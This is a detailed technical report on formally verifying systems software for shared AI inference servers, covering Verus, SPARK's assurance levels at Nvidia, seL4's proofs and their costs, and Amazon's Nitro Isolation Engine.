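No solver can decide every formula that contains "for all" or "there exists", so Verus's solver uses patterns, called triggers, to decide which values to try. In the cache-block contract, a natural trigger is `owns(owner@, t, k)`. The solver would then apply the ownership condition only to bytes for which that expression appears in the proof. The solver may miss a fact the proof needs if a trigger is too narrow, and it generates so many facts that it runs out of time if the trigger is too broad. Verus chooses narrow triggers by default, which gives the programmer more work at first but causes fewer timeouts in large projects.

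Because the search relies on such rules of thumb, proofs can be unstable. A harmless edit or a new solver version can change the search order, and a proof that used to take a second may time out. The code is still correct, but somebody has to add hints before the team can release it. Smaller functions and contracts that hide irrelevant details reduce this problem. In Hifitime, 57 of 158 automatically generated harnesses exceeded a 60-second limit until contracts meant Kani no longer had to recheck the same loop for every caller.

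Every proof also depends on code that the programmers have chosen to trust. Besides Verus, its solver and the Rust compiler, Atmosphere relies on about 3,000 lines of unverified Rust, which mostly set up the hardware. It has about twice as many verified lines. In an inference server, the main trusted code would be the unsafe wrappers around PyTorch and CUDA. A programmer can give a wrapper a contract, but Verus assumes that the C++ code satisfies it without checking. Still, if the contract required every position in a sparse array to be valid, a verified Rust server couldn't pass a client's positions to PyTorch unchecked, as vLLM did.

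Keeping fast-changing code verified takes a lot of work. Rust's standard library has a new release every six weeks, and the contest uses a separate copy that its organizers update from time to time. The published results are for a version from October 2025. Growth in the number of hand-written contracts slowed at about that time, so the organizers turned to automatic harnesses. Harnesses are easier to maintain than Verus proofs because the tool can rerun them after each code change, while a Verus proof often needs repair.

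Verus is a poor fit for an inference engine's model code, because that code changes whenever developers add a new model. It is better suited to the table of cache-block owners, which is small and has rules that should rarely change. Boot firmware is also a promising candidate. Gordon et al. (2025) used Verus to verify a key property of an existing Rust bootloader for a root of trust, the component on which a machine's other security checks depend. They chose a bootloader because bootloaders are simple, low-level software that often has no memory allocator.

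## What do SPARK's assurance levels offer, and what has Nvidia done with them?

SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada, designed so a tool can prove properties of a program before it runs. Its five assurance levels let a team decide how much to prove about each part of the code. Nvidia has used SPARK since 2019 for small, security-critical parts of its GPU firmware, and its engineers report that the SPARK code runs as fast as C. Most of the published evidence comes from AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, and it doesn't include a full list of the firmware that uses SPARK.

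### Ada with proofs

Ada dates from the 1980s and, like Rust, stops the program with an error when an index is out of range. Programmers can also attach contracts to a procedure. The preconditions and postconditions in these contracts correspond to `requires` and `ensures` in Verus. An Ada compiler can turn contracts into run-time checks, while SPARK's prover, GNATprove, instead tries to show that they hold for every input.

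SPARK is a subset of Ada that leaves out the features that are hardest to reason about. AdaCore and Thales' *Implementation Guidance for the Adoption of SPARK* (2018) lists pointers and exception handling as excluded. The restriction on pointers has since loosened, and AdaCore's *Investing in SPARK* lists memory ownership checking among the tool's functions. Code that doesn't fit the subset can stay in ordinary Ada or C and link with the SPARK code.

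| Level | What the tools establish | What the developer adds | Where the guidance recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK subset | Markers on the SPARK code; rewrites of forbidden features | Only as a step towards higher levels |
| Bronze | The code initializes data before reading it and uses global data only as intended | Data-flow contracts, where useful | As much of the code as possible |
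| Silver | No run-time errors, such as buffer overflows or division by zero | Preconditions, number ranges, loop invariants | Critical software, by default |
| Gold | Selected safety or security properties | Contracts that state those properties | Only the code those properties concern |
| Platinum | Full functional correctness | A complete specification | Not during initial adoption |

Each level includes the ones below it. Code at the Stone level can still fail in many ways when it runs. Silver provides the first two of the four guarantees, no undefined behaviour and no run-time errors, and Platinum provides functional correctness.

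### The cache-block copy from Bronze to Gold

In SPARK, the copy might look like this at Silver:

```ada
type Count is range 0 .. 2**32 - 1;
type Bytes is array (Count range <>) of Byte;

procedure Copy_Block (Dst : in out Bytes; Src : in Bytes; I, N : in Count)
with
  Global  => null,                             -- Bronze
  Depends => (Dst => (Dst, Src, I, N)),        -- Bronze
  Pre     => Dst'First = 0 and Src'First = 0   -- Silver
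             and N <= Src'Length
             and N <= Dst'Length and I <= Dst'Length - N
is
begin
   Dst (I .. I + N - 1) := Src (0 .. N - 1);
end Copy_Block;
```

At Bronze, GNATprove checks the code against the first two contracts. `Global => null` means the procedure uses no global data, and `Depends` lists everything that can influence the new contents of `Dst`. GNATprove also rejects a call in which `Dst` and `Src` overlap. If the developer had declared `Dst` as a pure output, the tool would warn that some of it might be uninitialized, because the copy fills only part of the buffer.

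`Depends` contracts can support a simple form of noninterference. *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder* (Dross, Foliard et al., 2019) describes how the developers of SHOLIS, a system for helicopter operations on ships, used data-flow contracts to keep less critical code from interfering with the most critical parts. A KV-cache pool would be harder to divide this way, because the analysis largely treats an array as a single object. It could separate two tenants' buffers if they were separate variables, but not two blocks in one pool. The analysis also doesn't cover timing.

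At Silver, GNATprove has to show that both ranges lie within their arrays. It can't do this without the precondition, which requires *i* ≤ *c* − *n* and so ensures that *i* + *n* − 1 ≤ *c* − 1, the last position in `Dst`. GNATprove must then prove the precondition at every call from SPARK code, so the code that receives a request has to test *i* and *n* and reject bad values. GNATprove can't check calls from C, so the developer should keep the precondition as a run-time check if a C program calls the procedure.

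The sum can't wrap here, because `Count` is an ordinary Ada integer type and the compiler calculates *i* + *n* in 64 bits. With *i* = 4,294,967,280 and *n* = 32, the sum is 4,294,967,312. Ada also has modular types, which do wrap, but a caller that used one for the faulty test would fail verification, as in Verus.

For Gold, the developer picks a property that matters and states it. In a shared cache, that property could be that a copy never changes another tenant's data. The procedure needs an extra parameter, the tenant `T`, and two more conditions:

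```ada
  Pre  => ...  -- as before, and
          (for all K in I .. I + N - 1 => Owns (T, K)),
  Post => (for all K in Dst'Range =>
             (if not Owns (T, K) then Dst (K) = Dst'Old (K)))
```

`Owns` looks up byte `K` in the table of block owners, which the `Global` contract must now list. The copy changes only bytes from *i* to *i* + *n* − 1, and the precondition requires `T` to own all of them, so every other tenant's bytes stay the same. To also prove that the copied bytes are correct, the developer would write the full contract from the Verus example, which is Platinum level for this one procedure.

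GNATprove runs with the same settings at Silver and Gold, and only the developer's goals differ. Silver can leave the correctness of algorithms to testing. For a cryptographic library that AdaCore describes, the developers proved the absence of run-time errors but checked the algorithms with 35,982 test vectors and 146 unit tests.

### What each level costs

According to the guidance, reaching Stone takes large but shallow rewrites, mainly to remove pointers and turn functions with side effects into procedures. Dross and colleagues report times measured at Thales, a defence and electronics company, where most of the engineers knew Ada but not formal methods. Two of the paper's nine authors work for AdaCore, whose experts helped with some of the projects.

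| Task at Thales | Effort |
|---|---|
| Stone for a mature program of about 300,000 lines | Unfinished after 5 person-days |
| Stone to Silver for a few hundred lines of serialization code | Less than half a person-day |
| Gold for one property of generated serialization code | 2 person-days |
| Stone to Silver for 7,000 lines of control logic | Less than 1 person-day |
| Gold contracts for that control logic | Less than 1 person-day |

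The times depend more on the kind of code than on its length. The control logic had simple states and transitions, which the prover handled without hints. By contrast, an engineer needed less than an hour to set up tests for a numerical procedure of under ten lines, but about ten times as long to write contracts for it.

The procedure's original contract was also false because it required a time value to increase strictly, and adding a small floating-point number to a large one may leave the large one unchanged. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 is still 16,777,216. Thales decided not to pursue Gold for numerical code in the near future, and a model's arithmetic would raise the same difficulty.

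All of these programs were already in Ada. A team starting from C has to translate the code first. Thales tried this with part of a cryptographic library during a six-month internship. The project reached Gold for selected security requirements, such as erasing sensitive working data. In a second version built on an Ada library, GNATprove could prove 90% of the code automatically once the developers added the necessary contracts.

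### Nvidia's trial and what followed

In late 2018, Nvidia's software security team tried SPARK on two C programs. One was a root of trust for several other security processors, and the other resized protected regions under a real-time operating system. A small team converted nearly all of the code in three months, according to AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*. AdaCore doesn't give the programs' lengths or the team's exact size, so the trial can't be compared with Thales's figures or with the Verus projects.

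Nvidia had five developers trained in SPARK at the end of the trial and more than fifty by the second quarter of 2022. One firmware team had 20 engineers working on functions such as secure boot, firmware updates and recovery. Nvidia used SPARK mostly for small programs where a fault would do the most damage.

The published comparisons with C are engineers' impressions without numbers:

- **Speed and size:** Cameron Buschardt, who designs an embedded operating system at Nvidia, compared new SPARK modules with equivalent ones in C. The machine code was almost identical, and he saw no difference in performance. His team had proved all the properties it needed, so it could leave out the run-time checks.
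- **Effort:** James Xu, who manages GPU software security, had expected development to take twice as long as in C. He later called the actual effect "a minor annoyance", provided that a team uses SPARK for small, well-isolated components.

Both men spoke as customers in AdaCore's marketing material, though Buschardt also says there that his first attempts at harder proofs were "disastrous". His claim about speed is plausible, because SPARK compiles directly to machine code and a proved program needs no run-time checks. Xu's claim about effort is harder to judge without hours or line counts.

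Nvidia has confirmed its use of SPARK independently of AdaCore's case study. In *Maximum Security Vision*, Nvidia's Sundaram says the company uses Ada and SPARK in certain firmware elements.

### Which GPU firmware is in SPARK?

| Firmware | What it does | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Runs first and can't be changed after manufacture | Portions are in SPARK |
| Image checks | Authenticate the GPU's firmware and check its integrity | In SPARK |
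| Secure monitor | Controls access to protected functions | AdaCore lists it among SPARK uses |
| Separation kernel | Divides a processor between isolated programs | Verified components are in SPARK |
| Attestation library | Helps a GPU prove its identity and state | In SPARK; integration planned in 2023 |
| Foundation Security Processor firmware | Authenticates the next stage of firmware at start-up | Language not public |
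| GSP resource manager | Carries out the driver's commands | Language not public |

The first four rows come from AdaCore's case study, which doesn't connect the components to particular GPU models. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025), a report on a talk by Nvidia staff, describes all of the boot ROM and separation kernel as SPARK code. AdaCore's narrower claim, that parts of them are, is safer to rely on. AdaCore's *Using RecordFlux and SPARK to Implement SPDM for Secure Computing* (2023) says that Nvidia would integrate the attestation library into its firmware, but doesn't establish that the library shipped.

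The last two rows matter most for AI serving. The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how the security processor authenticates a first piece of firmware, which then loads the resource manager on the GSP, the GPU's management processor. Proving the boot code correct doesn't remove memory errors from the resource manager, which handles the driver's commands.

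The separation kernel shows why proof can be worth the effort. According to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), each Nvidia chipset contains 10 to 40 RISC-V processors, and more than 30 control applications share one software stack, including this kernel. Nvidia only has to prove shared code once to benefit on every chip. A small team that runs a few servers can't spread the effort so widely.

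### The published reference process

Nvidia also chose SPARK for DriveOS, its operating software for cars. With AdaCore, it published a reference process for meeting ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, up to its strictest level. The process covers verification of individual software units and lets a team prove all, some or none of a unit, using other checks for the rest. Nvidia's *Software Unit Verification Checklists* mark which items apply up to SPARK's Platinum level.

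Nvidia and AdaCore state that the document doesn't represent their current internal processes, so it isn't evidence of how Nvidia develops GPU firmware. It also excludes concurrency, the porting of C and C++ code, and units that mix Ada with other languages, all of which an inference server involves. However, the process lists the assumptions that GNATprove depends on and assigns each to a step in which somebody must check it, which would be useful to any verification team.

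### Flaws that the proofs did not cover

In 2021, Nvidia's offensive security researchers tested some of this firmware, SPARK code running on a RISC-V processor, but the weakness they found was in the RISC-V specification, according to AdaCore's *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (2021). *Glitching RISC-V chips* (Zabrocki and Matrosov, 2021) describes an attack that corrupts MTVEC, the register that holds the address where the processor continues after an exception. Anyone who can change that address and cause an exception can choose which code runs next.

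The attackers used glitching, a physical disturbance that makes a processor misbehave for a moment. A SPARK proof assumes that the processor executes every instruction correctly, so it can't protect against this attack. The protection has to come from hardware, and NVIDIA says it added countermeasures against fault-injection attacks such as glitching to its Turing and Ampere GPUs.

A year later, Tereshkin and Zabrocki's *Exploitation in the era of formal verification* (2022) presented real vulnerabilities in formally proven software, with a working exploit for one of them. The abstract doesn't name the affected products. Moy's *When Formal Verification with SPARK is the Strongest Link* describes the flaws found in SPARK projects as errors in software design and in hardware-software interfaces. A proof can miss both kinds. If the specification permits an unsafe sequence of steps, code that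 meets the specification can still carry it out. If the developer's model of a hardware register is wrong, the proof may not hold for the real device.

Moy also reports that the researchers reviewed 17 projects and compared three in SPARK with six in C or C++. They found fewer security bugs in the SPARK projects and could spend their time on deeper ones. This is the best evidence that SPARK improved Nvidia's firmware, because the reviewers were trying to break it. But Moy heads AdaCore's static analysis unit, gives no bug counts, and doesn't say whether the projects were similar in size. Nvidia tends to use SPARK for small programs, which would have fewer bugs in any language.

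Even with a perfect specification, SPARK proofs have two other limits. GNATprove doesn't detect when a program runs out of memory, as AdaCore noted in 2021, so a Silver proof wouldn't rule out a fault like Triton's oversized stack array. And when SPARK code calls C, SPARK can prove the call's precondition but developers have to test its postcondition, according to Marko Mitic of Nvidia, quoted in AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025).

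### What a Rust team can take from the levels

A team that writes safe Rust already has most of Stone and Bronze, because the compiler checks initialization and ownership on every build. Rust mainly lacks a counterpart to `Depends`. Kani and Verus can take selected functions to Silver by proving that those functions don't panic. With contracts for selected properties, both tools can reach something like Gold, and Verus is the more natural choice for Platinum.

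For such a team, Silver is therefore the first level that takes real work. It would have prevented the panic in Hugging Face's tokenizer library, which safe Rust allowed. Altran UK, an engineering company, has used SPARK for decades and helped develop it, and its experience suggests making Silver the usual target. Dross and colleagues explain that Altran adds Gold when a property is easy to prove but hard to test, and reserves Platinum for the two highest safety classes. Projects that depart from the usual levels must justify this during planning. Altran's classes reflect risks to people, so a server team would instead have to rank its components by what an attacker could gain from each.

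Altran has also tried a less laborious way to check functional behaviour. Its developers prove the absence of run-time errors, write functional contracts, and then run the program on randomly generated inputs, checking the contracts at run time. A Rust team could do the same by using Kani to rule out panics in its cache manager and a fuzzer to test the ownership rules. The fuzzer would test those rules only on the inputs it generated, but the team could later prove them with Verus.

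## What do full proofs such as seL4's establish, and what do they cost?

A full proof shows that all of a component's code meets a complete specification. SPARK users would call this Platinum level. The best-documented example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers proved that the C code does only what the specification allows, and later that the kernel keeps programs apart except where a policy lets them communicate. The original project took more than 20 person-years, about 40% of it spent on tools that later projects can reuse. Amazon has since applied similar methods to the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of its hypervisor that separates customers' virtual machines, but it hasn't published how much effort this took.

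### From specification to machine code

Like Atmosphere, seL4 is a microkernel. A process can use a page of memory or a message channel only if it holds an access token for it. (The developers call these tokens capabilities, but the kernel checks them in software, unlike CHERI's.) Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe the kernel at four levels of detail:

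1. The abstract specification states what each system call does, including what happens when it fails, and leaves some choices open.
2. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into the language of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant.
3. The C code does the same work faster. The developers wrote it by hand.
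4. The machine code is what the compiler makes of the C.

Each level refines the one above it, which means it can't do anything that the level above doesn't allow:

behaviours(machine code) ⊆ behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(executable) ⊆ behaviours(abstract)

To prove one of these steps, the developers define a relation *R* between the states of two neighbouring levels. They must show that whenever *R*(*a*, *s*) holds and the lower level can move from *s* to *s*′, the upper level can move from *a* to some *a*′ for which *R*(*a*′, *s*′) holds. Every run of the lower level then matches a run of the upper one.

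Suppose the kernel performed the cache-block copy. The abstract specification would allow two outcomes: the kernel copies the *n* bytes and changes nothing else, or it returns an error because *i* + *n* exceeds *c*. With the wrapping sum, the C code would write outside the buffer. The specification doesn't allow that, so the proof would fail at this point.

Isabelle checks every step of a proof, but people have to find most of the steps. Verus leaves much of that work to a solver. In the seL4 proof, 80% of the work of linking the two specifications went into invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every system call. The proof has more than 150 of them.

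The invariants about reusing memory show why they are hard. Before the kernel reuses a region, it must be sure that nothing still refers to an object there. Searching all of memory would take too long, so the kernel looks only at a tree that records which access token came from which. If the region's token has no descendants, the kernel reuses the region. The proof that this quick test is enough goes roughly as follows:

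1. Every object that refers to other objects has an access token somewhere.
2. Any token for an object inside the region is a descendant of the region's token.
3. So if the region's token has no descendants, the region contains no object in use, and another invariant ensures that nothing else refers to what is left there.

A KV-cache manager that returns blocks to a pool would need a similar argument to rule out reads of stale blocks.

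The developers also designed the kernel to make such proofs easier. Most system calls check all their arguments before changing anything, so a call that fails has nothing to undo. The kernel runs on one core and keeps interrupts off except at a few points where it checks for them.

A tool checks the last step, from C to machine code, by translating both versions of each function into the same form and using two solvers to determine whether they match. In 2014 this worked for all the C functions in the original proof at a moderate compiler optimization level, where system calls are typically 15–25% slower than at the usual level. At the usual level it worked for 214 of 266 functions. The tool found no genuine compiler bugs, but its success means that users no longer have to trust the compiler.

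Together these proofs establish the first three of the four guarantees. As long as their assumptions hold, the verified code never crashes, never writes out of bounds, and finishes every system call.

### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel can meet its specification and still be insecure if the specification itself is insecure. seL4's developers therefore proved security properties of the abstract specification, and refinement extends those properties to the C code.

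An access policy is a graph in which each program and its memory have a label, and arrows between labels show who may read, write or send messages to whom. The integrity proof shows that a system call by program A changes only what the policy lets A change. A companion proof shows that A can't gain more authority than the policy gives it, provided the policy doesn't let A control other programs or pass them access tokens. If A and B are tenants with no arrow from A to B, A's system calls can't change B's private memory. These proofs took only 7.4 person-months, because the developers could ignore the C code.

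Confidentiality is a form of noninterference, so its proof compares two runs. The runs start in states that look the same to B but may differ elsewhere. If the running program is allowed to send information to B, the states must also look the same to that program. After one step from each state, the resulting states must still look the same to B.

Refinement doesn't automatically preserve this property. Suppose the specification lets the kernel set a public variable to either 0 or 1. An implementation that chooses 0 when a secret is non-zero and 1 otherwise meets the specification, but anyone who reads the variable learns whether the secret is zero. The developers had to remove every such choice from the specification if a program could observe its outcome.

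They also changed the scheduler, because a program could otherwise learn about another from when it got to run. The new scheduler runs groups of programs in a fixed rotation. When one tenant has nothing to do, the kernel can't give its turn to another, so that time is wasted, which would matter on an expensive AI server. The whole confidentiality project took 40.7 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

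There is some practical evidence that this isolation works. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes tests on an autonomous Boeing helicopter whose mission computer ran seL4. A team of professional attackers received full control of a Linux virtual machine on that computer, but couldn't break out of it or disturb the rest of the system. The same team had successfully attacked baseline versions of the programme's test vehicles.

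### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still have to trust:

- **Low-level code:** about 340 lines of assembly on Arm, which enter and leave the kernel and control the hardware, and about 1,200 lines that start it up.
- **Hardware:** the processor works as its formal model predicts, and the kernel manages the caches and address-translation hardware correctly. A glitching attack like the one on Nvidia's RISC-V processors would break this assumption.
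- **The kernel's own use of virtual memory:** the developers chose the conditions for this part by hand, and Isabelle doesn't check that they thought of all of them.
- **Devices:** no device writes to memory by itself, or else someone has verified its driver.
- **Timing:** the confidentiality proof doesn't cover what a program can learn from how long things take.

The assumption about devices is a serious problem for AI serving, because GPUs read and write main memory directly. An IOMMU can restrict that access, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* says that no verified version of the kernel accounts for the IOMMU. A GPU server built on seL4 would therefore have to trust its GPU driver, or trust unverified code to restrict the GPU's memory access.

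The proofs also apply only to particular processors and settings. In this table, "fast path" means an optimized route for the most common messages between processes, and "hypervisor mode" means hardware support for virtual machines.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Proof down to machine code | Hypervisor mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (one board) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
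| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except the fast path | Yes | Not listed | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except the fast path | Not listed | Not listed | No |

The seL4 project recently announced the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. All these proofs are for a single core. Heiser (2026) says work is in progress on a version that runs a separate kernel on each core. A typical GPU server has many x86 cores and runs virtual machines, so it fits none of the rows in the table.

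Timing leaks may take longer to deal with. The seL4 developers have a mechanism called time protection, which is meant to stop programs from learning about each other through shared hardware such as caches. In June 2026, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) was still discussing the obstacles to proving that the mechanism works.

### Reconciling the cost figures

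The published figures for seL4's original proof, finished in 2009, range from 12 to 25 person-years and from under $350 to $700 per line. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* and Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* both come from the group that did the work. Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's developers, gives another figure in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, a 2016 post on his blog, microkerneldude.

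| Source | Person-years | What the figure covers | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy Systems | 25 | Design, documentation, code and proof | Not given |
| Klein | 25 | The verification project, including discarded work | $700 |
| Klein | About 12 | The proof of the kernel itself | Under $350 |
| Klein and colleagues (2014) | 22.7 | 2.2 for the kernel, 9 for tools, 11.5 for specifications and proof | $362 |
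| Klein and colleagues (2014) | 8 | Forecast for a similar new kernel with the existing tools | $127 |
| microkerneldude | Not given | Kernel and proof, without one-off tools | Under $400 |

The person-year estimates for seL4 agree fairly well. The 12 in Klein's paper is close to the 11.5 in the later breakdown, and the 25 is an earlier round number that includes exploratory work the team didn't use. The two sources for the 25 differ on whether it includes writing the kernel, which took only 2.2 person-years.

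The dollar figures differ because the papers price labour differently. Klein's $700 per line works out to $28 per line for each person-year, and the 2014 paper's $362 to $16. Heiser's "under $400" seems to be the $362, which includes the tools. Without them, the kernel and its proof took 13.7 person-years, or about $218 per line at the lower rate and $384 at the higher one, so "under $400" is right at either rate. At $300,000 a year per engineer, the same work would cost about $470 per line, so person-years are the safer figure to plan with.

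By 2014 the team had also verified the fast path, the security properties, the machine code and a design for setting up systems on the kernel, which brought the total effort to about 31 person-years. The proof grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to over 600,000 by the time *Provably Trustworthy Systems* was published.

seL4's original proof has 23 lines for each line of C, or 27 counting only the 7,500 lines of C that it covers. The Verus systems in the earlier table mostly needed two to five lines of proof per line of code. Excluding work on tools, seL4's developers wrote and verified about 46 lines of code per person-month, while Atmosphere's developers wrote and verified 340 to 430. Part of this gain comes from Rust and Verus, but Atmosphere's developers could also learn from seL4, and their proof relies on the Rust compiler.

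A program much larger than seL4 would probably take more effort per line to verify. In the seL4 proofs, Klein and colleagues found that specification length grows in proportion to code size, and effort in proportion to proof length, but proof length grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved. If this held for whole systems, ten times as much code would take a hundred times the effort, or about 1,100 person-years instead of 11. This extrapolation is rough because the quadratic relationship comes from individual statements within a proof. Code with cleaner divisions should also be easier to verify than a microkernel, whose parts depend heavily on each other. Even so, Klein considered it infeasible to prove the functional correctness of systems with millions of lines.

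### What it costs to change verified code

When the developers change the kernel, they have to repair every proof that the change breaks. Klein and colleagues give four examples:

| Change to seL4 | Time to build | Time to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimization | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| A system call that combines several existing ones | 1 day | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
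| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use tokens for replying to a message | Not given | About 1 person-year |

Adding the reply tokens changed less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took 17% of the original effort. The kernel had created and deleted tokens only under tight restrictions, and now it had to do both while sending a message, which broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on. Prefix caching would be a similar change for a verified cache manager, so its developers would benefit from settling such features before they start the proof.

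The work of repairing proofs also affects speed. In 2014 the verified fast path took 227 processor cycles to send a message, and the best unverified version took 188. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but didn't think every small gain was worth a new proof.

Verification also saves work, because verified code needs no fixes for implementation bugs. In one case, the invariants let the developers replace a 20-line optimization with a single line.

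### Can verified code become cheaper than ordinary code?

Heiser argued in 2016 that verified software would eventually cost no more than ordinary software, and less if one counts the cost of the bugs it avoids. His argument rests on three premises.

**The gap is already small.** He estimated that seL4 took two to three times the effort of Pistachio, an earlier microkernel that a similar team wrote without proofs. Pistachio took about six person-years, so his estimate is right if one excludes the work on seL4's tools. Other comparisons use a standard cost model's estimate that ordinary development of seL4 would have taken four person-years. The 2014 paper says verified code takes twice as much effort, based on its forecast of eight person-years for a new kernel. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* says five times as much, which is closer to what the team spent.

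**Tools can do much of the proof.** Heiser's group developed Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code along with a proof that the C is correct. The group wrote a file system in Cogent and verified two of its operations, which took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Heiser warned against reading too much into this, because the two operations totaled only 500 lines. The file system also used about twice as much processor time as its C equivalents.

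**Ordinary code costs more later.** Cost comparisons with verified code usually stop when the code is finished, so they leave out the years developers then spend finding and fixing bugs in ordinary code.

A proof saves money overall if *P* + *M* < *B*, where *P* is the extra cost of the first proof, *M* is the cost of repairing it over the software's life, and *B* is what the avoided bugs would have cost. Based on the 2014 forecast, *P* is about four person-years for a new kernel like seL4. One change like the reply tokens adds another person-year to *M*, so the proof would have to save about five person-years of debugging and security incidents.

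That seems achievable for a hypervisor that millions of customers share and whose basic functions rarely change, but not for an inference engine's fast-changing model code. Heiser expected the gap to close within a few years, but according to the seL4 project's list of configurations, verification still takes longer than ordinary development.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

A cloud hypervisor also has to manage devices, start and stop machines and communicate with the provider's control systems. Amazon avoided proving all of this code correct by moving the isolation into a small Rust component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. It runs beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the rest of the hypervisor has to go through a small set of calls and can't access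 customers' data directly. Amazon has made the engine available on all its servers with Graviton5, its own Arm processor.

The engineers planned for proof from the first line of code. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, says they defined μRust, a restricted subset of Rust that is just large enough for the engine, and described its meaning in Isabelle/HOL. They wrote the specifications in separation logic, where *P* ∗ *Q* means that *P* and *Q* describe separate parts of memory. Its most useful rule is:

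If {*P*} code {*Q*}, then {*P* ∗ *R*} code {*Q* ∗ *R*}.

The braces enclose what is true before and after the code runs. For the cache-block copy, *P* would describe the source and destination blocks, and *R* the other tenants' blocks. Once engineers have proved the copy correct for its own two blocks, without mentioning the other tenants, the rule shows that it leaves the other tenants' blocks unchanged.

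To prove a function correct, the engineers work backwards from the result they want and calculate the weakest condition that guarantees it. For the copy, this condition includes *i* + *n* ≤ *c*. Tools written for the project automate part of this work.

The engine also has to run on many cores, which seL4's proofs don't cover. The engineers used Verus and Iris, a framework for proofs about concurrent programs, to verify the locks and barriers that coordinate the cores. These proofs are separate from the main one in Isabelle, so the engineers have to make sure the proofs in all three tools use the same assumptions about the locks. They also use Kani and ordinary testing.

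The main proofs establish all four guarantees for the calls they cover. The confidentiality proof shows that one virtual machine's private state stays hidden from others, except for information it is allowed to release. The integrity proof shows that operations on one machine don't change another's private state.

Mulligan reported about 260,000 lines of specifications and proofs in December 2025 and said they covered "all operations". In a 2026 conference talk, Becker, Chong and colleagues gave a total of about 330,000 lines but a more limited list:

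- **Covered:** the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls, and some of the code that handles memory faults and other exceptions.
- **Still to come:** management of PCI devices, and the virtual interrupt controller.

The later list is safer to rely on. Saidi also limits the claim to the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. PCI is the most important gap for AI serving, because servers connect their GPUs through it. Amazon's proofs don't yet show that the engine gives a GPU to the right customer or takes it back properly.

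The proofs also depend on the Rust compiler and the hardware working correctly, and on μRust having the same meaning as the Rust code that gets compiled. Amazon hasn't announced a proof down to machine code like the one for seL4 on 32-bit Arm. It plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, which would let them check these points.

Amazon's announcements include no staffing or cost figures. They also omit the number of lines of Rust, so outsiders can't calculate a proof-to-code ratio. At the original seL4 team's rate of about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 330,000 lines would take 33 person-years. The true figure could easily be half or double that, since Amazon's engineers have better automation and may count lines differently.

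### Where the bugs were

The proof found 144 bugs in seL4's C code before the kernel went into use, in addition to the 16 that testing and student projects had found by the time verification began in earnest. Many of the 144 were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one part of the code compared the result with zero. Bugs like this could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

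Since 2009, according to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code, despite continual testing and more than a decade of use. The project has a strong interest in this claim, but its code and proofs are public, so anyone who found a counterexample could publish it. The project does report bugs in every kind of code that the proofs leave out:

- **Unverified configurations:** the seL4 release notes for version 14.0.0 describe a critical flaw in the version that uses Intel's support for virtual machines. A process with two particular kinds of access token could crash the whole system. This is the version that an x86 cloud server would need.
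- **Hardware assumptions:** until version 16.0.0, a process on 32-bit Arm could use an old token to ask for cache maintenance on a page that was no longer mapped. seL4 (2026) says this could crash the kernel. 32-bit Arm has the most complete set of proofs, but they assume that cache operations don't affect the kernel, which presumably explains why they missed the flaw.
- **Code awaiting proof:** the fast path had a few errors in rare cases until the developers verified it. The checks that fixed them raised the time to send a message from 224 to 259 cycles, before later optimizations brought it down again.

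CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, has a similar record. The seL4 project quotes a study in which researchers spent about six years of processor time generating test programs for CompCert. In early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested that they couldn't get to translate a program wrongly. It had none of the bugs that they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler.

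These cases suggest where a team with a verified component should focus its testing. The seL4 developers run hundreds of tests on every change, and test the parts that the proofs assume are correct especially thoroughly. They also test the verified code to check whether the specification describes what users want.

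## What keeps customers apart on shared inference hardware?

A shared inference engine keeps customers apart mostly through tables that record which request and which cache block belong to whom. These tables can be wrong even when the code is memory-safe. A correct engine can also reveal what a customer has sent, because it answers faster when its cache already holds the same text. Operators can separate customers more strongly by giving them their own caches, GPUs or virtual machines, but each option reduces the savings from sharing.

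| What tenants share | What separates them | What can still cross |
|---|---|---|
| A batch and the KV cache | The engine's tables and cache keys | Cache timing, mixed-up requests |
| The engine's process, but no cached text | The engine's tables and scheduler | Delays from each other's load, mixed-up requests |
| A GPU, with separate processes | The driver and the GPU's page tables | Leftover data, bit flips |
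| A host, with separate GPUs | Containers or a hypervisor | Container escapes, hypervisor flaws |

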